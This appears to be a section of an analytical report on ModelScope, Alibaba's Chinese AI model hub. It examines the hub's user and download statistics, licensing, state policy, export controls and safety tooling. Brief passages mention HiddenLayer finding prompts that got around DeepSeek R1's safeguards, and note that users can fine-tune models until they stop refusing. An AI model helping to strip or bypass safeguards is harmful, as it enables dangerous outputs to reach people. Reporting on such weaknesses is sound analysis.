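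Moonshot's licence for K3 is less generous. Lv calls it a modified MIT licence, but the model card names a separate Kimi K3 License, and 许 describes its commercial terms. Any product built on K3 must prominently display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A company that sells access to the model also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Alibaba takes in far more than that, so Alibaba Cloud would need an agreement to sell access to K3, even though anyone can download the model from ModelScope.

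No public evidence shows that ModelScope favours Qwen over its rivals' models. The two round-ups from July 2025 are a small sample, but they suggest it doesn't. Together they recommend eleven models or model families, none of them from Alibaba. Baidu leads one list and Moonshot the other, and the recommendations even include Hugging Face's SmolLM3. One round-up does promote a charting tool from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group and a tutorial on running Qwen3, and the other mentions Alibaba's WebSailor-3B without recommending it.

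Two newsletters can't settle whether ModelScope favours Alibaba's models, particularly as Alibaba may have had no major release in those weeks. Favouritism would be more likely to show up in the order of search results, on the front page or in the choice of models for API-Inference. ModelScope reportedly chooses models for API-Inference mainly by popularity, which would also reward any model the site had already promoted. Someone could check for favouritism by recording search positions over several months and comparing them with download counts, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The faster downloads that Alibaba's cloud customers get apply to every developer's models.

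## How far ModelScope serves as a national hub: use, rules and safety checks

Alibaba says ModelScope has 33 million users, far more than Hugging Face. All the published figures for ModelScope's size come from Alibaba or the platform itself, and the best-known rankings of open models don't count downloads from the platform.

### Users and models

TechNode and Alizila published the early figures. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) gives the 2025 figures. Zhou Jingren also gave these at ModelScope's first developer conference, as 李 (2025) reported in *魔搭社区2周年*. Alibaba Cloud supplied the March 2026 figures in gmt8press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). "Magic Community" is a loose translation of ModelScope's Chinese name. The newest user count comes from a speech by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, on 3 November 2026,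 which 廖 (2026) covers in *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation*.

| Date | Users or developers | Models | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1 million | Not given | China Daily |
| July 2023 | 2 million | About 1,000 | TechNode |
| June 2024 | 5 million | 5,000 | Alizila |
| June 2025 | 16 million | 70,000 | China Daily, 李 |
| March 2026 | 25 million | 170,000 | gmt8press, Dai and colleagues |
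| November 2026 | 33 million | 120,000 | 廖 |

The number of users has grown by about a million a month since mid-2025. The number of models seems to have fallen by 50,000 between March and November 2026, to 120,000, but this is probably an error. Tsai gave only the user figure, and the article gives no source for the number of models. Removing that many models would probably have attracted attention, so the 120,000 is more likely to be out of date or to leave out some kinds of model.

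Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. It had passed 3 million models by December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Nvidia's figure of 18 million users dates from September. ModelScope would therefore have nearly twice as many users as Hugging Face and about a twentieth as many models.

The user counts aren't comparable, because neither company has said what it counts as a user. The number could include every account ever registered or only recently active people. Alibaba's sources also call the same people "users" in one place and "developers" in another. People may register on ModelScope for reasons that have little to do with downloading models, such as competitions, free API requests and free GPU time, which Dai and colleagues put at more than 100 million hours. Anyone can download a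 public model without an account, so a count of accounts would also miss some of the people who download models.

Tsai's statement that the developers come from 239 countries and regions should also be treated with caution. The standard international list of countries and territories has 249 entries, including some uninhabited islands, so the figure probably includes every place from which anyone has connected.

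A hub with a small fraction of Hugging Face's models could still meet most of the demand if it had the popular ones. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads.

### Downloads that the rankings leave out

Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face in *The ATOM Report*, the usual source for comparing Chinese and American open models. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025 and led by 1.15 billion to 723 million by March 2026. In their data, any request to Hugging Face's file servers counts as a download, so a test program that fetches a small model a hundred times can add a hundred downloads, while a company that copies a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds one.

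Lambert and Brand acknowledge that their data leave out ModelScope, among other channels. They argue that the main trends hold anyway, because their other data, such as traffic on the model-access service OpenRouter, show the same trends. This is convincing for the comparison between China and America, since adding ModelScope would presumably widen China's lead. It is less convincing for comparisons among Chinese developers, because a company with mostly mainland Chinese users could rank low on Hugging Face and much higher on ModelScope, and none of the report's measures would show the difference.

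Other studies also leave out ModelScope. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, all on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own much-quoted finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year also covers only downloads from its platform.

Alibaba's figures for Qwen give a rough idea of how much is missing. The company said in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion. Hugging Face's figure covers only downloads on its own site in 2026, and Alibaba's is a cumulative total for all platforms, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* instead treats the difference as a sign that Alibaba's number was inflated. Lambert and Brand's data put Qwen at about 790 million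 downloads on Hugging Face by the end of January 2026, most of them from earlier years. Adding those earlier downloads to the 2026 figure accounts for most of the 3 billion and leaves perhaps a few hundred million for ModelScope and every other source. This estimate could be well off because the two counts use different methods, but if it is roughly right, even Alibaba's own models get most of their downloads from Hugging Face.

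### The ministry's 10 billion downloads

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gives a much larger figure. Its chief engineer, Wang Weiming, told a press conference on 20 July 2026 that open-source AI models had passed 10 billion cumulative downloads worldwide, as 陈 (2026) reported in *工信部：人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次*. Wang did not explain how the downloads were counted. 廖 says the figure covers models from several Chinese technology companies across the major global open-source communities, but does not name the companies or the sites.

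The total is nearly nine times what Lambert and Brand counted for Chinese models a few months earlier. Part of the difference could come from models they exclude, such as image generators, and from altered copies posted by other people. The total may also include downloads from ModelScope and other Chinese hubs, but there is no way to tell how many.

The figure also hasn't changed. CGTN (2026) had already reported "more than 10 billion" in April, without a source, and 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) repeated the ministry's number in November. Qwen alone gained well over 200 million downloads a month on Hugging Face during 2026, so the real total must have grown by more than a billion between those reports. The 10 billion is best read as a milestone that officials say Chinese models have passed, and it can't show how much of their distribution goes through ModelScope.

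### Why users choose ModelScope

ModelScope surveyed its users for its April 2026 report. Dai and colleagues conclude that Chinese hubs are no longer "second-best alternatives" that people adopt merely because of network limits or compliance requirements. Respondents could choose several reasons for using a site like ModelScope instead of, for example, Hugging Face:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
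|---|---|
| Application features, such as ready-to-run apps and competitions | 54.3% |
| Easy for beginners, with Chinese-language material | 53.9% |
| Network environment | 44.2% |
| Community activities | 42.7% |
| Free or cheap computing | 28.7% |
| Full set of development tools | 16.4% |

The third reason is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The Chinese edition, *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (戴, 周 and colleagues, 2026), defines "network environment" as fast access with no need for "special network tools", a common euphemism for VPNs. This fairly describes what a site inside the Great Firewall offers, and 4,533 of the 10,252 respondents chose it. The results show that most people have other reasons for using ModelScope, so the block is a major part of the explanation but not all of it.

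The questionnaire couldn't test the rest of the claim because it had no option for compliance and no question about whether people would switch to Hugging Face if they could open it. The options also left out the most obvious reason for visiting a model hub, that it has the models people want. Dai and colleagues also credit efficient tools for Chinese hubs' competitiveness, although tools were the least popular of the six reasons.

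The sample is also a problem, because ModelScope contacted more than 200,000 of its own users and kept "high-quality" responses equal to about 5% of that number. People who had tried the site and left, or who used a VPN to reach Hugging Face and never needed ModelScope, had little chance of being included. This makes the survey poor evidence of how ModelScope compares with its rivals, though it is reasonable evidence of what active users like about the site.

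### State support and the "national-level" hub

Chinese policy favours open models in general more clearly than it favours ModelScope. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report that the government's 2025 "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through the economy, calls for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". They find that policy documents link openness to wider participation, common technical standards and less dependence on foreign technology. A hub on Chinese servers fits the last aim particularly well, whoever runs it. 陈 and 贺 (2026) report that the current five-year plan also promises to build up the country's open-source system.

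Local governments offer support too. In 2025, Shanghai invited AI open-source communities to apply for recognition. The city's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) required a general-purpose community to have at least 10,000 registered developers, a government website registration and a record of holding events in the city. None of the listed conditions concerned safety tests. Developers could apply with a model that had at least 10,000 downloads across all Chinese and foreign sites, which gives them a small incentive to publish on more than one hub.

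The "national-level" AI open-source community that the industry ministry refers to is more likely AtomGit than ModelScope. 陈 and 贺 quote a ministry official who gave this community's size in mid-2026 as more than 11 million users and 70,000 models, but ModelScope had already announced 16 million users a year earlier. The OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source foundation, relaunched AtomGit with a new AI community in October 2025. Alibaba Cloud helped to develop it, according to Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025). An anonymous summary, 0dev's *China’s MIIT Unveils Action Plan to Support AI Startups and AtomGit Ecosystem*, calls AtomGit the national platform and says the ministry plans to expand it by 2028. State-owned enterprises also have their own community, which released its second version in July 2026, according to 千龙网's *从基础能力汇聚全面迈入产业深度赋能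 人工智能开源“焕新社区”2.0版发布* (2026).

ModelScope may be the largest Chinese hub, as its staff say, but that doesn't mean the state has chosen it as the national hub. If officials build up AtomGit, developers will have a domestic alternative that isn't run by a competitor, though Alibaba is also involved in AtomGit.

### The proposed export controls

The state could also restrict what Chinese hubs offer to foreigners. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies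 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under that exemption, models already on ModelScope could stay available to people abroad. A new model is a harder case because it isn't public until its developer releases it, and the offer of simplified licences suggests that some first releases would need permission. Publishing only on ModelScope might not avoid that requirement, since users in any country can download the site's public files. But if officials treated an upload to a Chinese server as a domestic release, a developer might publish there first and then claim the exemption when uploading the model to Hugging Face. Much depends on how the final rules define an export and a public release.

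### Rules for uploaders

When asked why ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent were willing to put their models on a competitor's site, Zhou told 李 that creators upload all the models themselves and that the platform does not intervene. Zhou was making a point about neutrality, but the answer oversimplifies how the site works, because ModelScope also holds re-uploads.

ModelScope also has to do some policing of its users and their uploads. China's Cybersecurity Law requires sites where users publish information to verify those users' identities and to remove any illegal content the sites discover. The identity requirement is consistent with the guide that says registering on ModelScope takes a mainland phone number and an identity card number. The removal requirement is easy to apply to a model card or a sample image, but harder to apply to weights, because nobody can tell from reading the numbers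 what text or pictures a model will produce.

Live demos and API-Inference raise the issue more directly because they generate content on ModelScope's servers, which is closer to what the 2023 rules on generative AI cover. The site has nearly 23,000 applications, and individual developers made about 95% of them, according to 廖. ModelScope's governance chapter does not describe a takedown procedure or give the number of models or applications removed.

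### Safety tools without a required test

ModelScope offers two main kinds of safety tool, evaluation software and guardrail models. The evaluation software runs a model through prepared tests and scores the results, so developers can find weaknesses before using the model in a product. The guardrail models screen users' prompts and the main model's answers, and can block either. Dai and colleagues present these tools as shared resources that make the whole industry safer.

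They do not describe any safety test that a model must pass before it appears on the site, so a model's presence on ModelScope is not evidence that anyone has tested it. ModelScope added 100,000 models in the nine months to March 2026, or roughly 370 a day. Automatic scans for malicious code could keep up with that pace, but seriously testing whether each model helps with cyberattacks or gives dangerous medical advice would take far more computing and expert time.

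The tools also work only if whoever downloads the model chooses to use them. A company building a customer-service chatbot has good reason to add a guardrail, but someone who wants harmful answers can run the model without one or fine-tune it until it stops refusing.

### The argument that openness exposes flaws

Dai and colleagues argue more broadly that open release is the best way to improve AI safety. They say many flaws in large models emerge only in varied real use, so developers can't find them all in advance. If anyone can examine and run a model, more people will find its flaws, share them and work on solutions.

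The first part is reasonable, since open weights let outsiders inspect a model and repeat each other's tests. But the argument also depends on developers disclosing their training data, methods and test results, and many open-weight releases include much less. Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it, and publishing the details may help attackers before users have a safer version.

Some of the report's examples support the argument better than others. After DeepSeek released R1, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed on the internet, including chat records. The problem was a badly secured company server. A company with only closed models could have made the same mistake, and Wiz didn't need the weights to discover it. R1's fame may have attracted the researchers, but that is separate from whether its weights were open. The English edition's footnote for this example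 leads to an article about the number of disabled people in China. 戴 and colleagues give the correct reference in the Chinese edition.

A better example comes from HiddenLayer, another security company, which found weaknesses in R1 itself. Certain prompts could get around the model's safeguards, and its written-out reasoning could leak information. But researchers regularly find similar problems in closed models by sending them requests, so the example doesn't show how much the open weights helped.

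The last example is OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models carry out tasks on a user's computer. After it became popular, people reported deleted files, leaked data and malicious plug-ins, and its developers responded with several rounds of fixes. This shows open development working, but only after users had been harmed. OpenClaw is also ordinary software, which developers can patch.

### Why removing a model does not recall it

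If ModelScope removed a dangerous model, existing copies would still work, because a downloaded model runs without contacting the hub. Only programs that download the model at start-up and have no saved copy would fail.

ModelScope couldn't reliably warn everyone who has a copy of a flawed model, because public downloads don't require an account. It also couldn't remove the official repository on Hugging Face or the copies on other Chinese hubs. Fine-tuned versions would remain too, often under different names and with the same flaw. For Qwen alone, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derived models, according to TNW.

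Removal would still have some effect inside China. Hugging Face is blocked there, so a beginner who couldn't find a model on ModelScope might give up, though a determined user could turn to a VPN, a mirror or another hub. A developer that discovers a serious flaw can publish corrected weights on both hubs and ask people to switch, but each user has to download the new files and replace the old ones.
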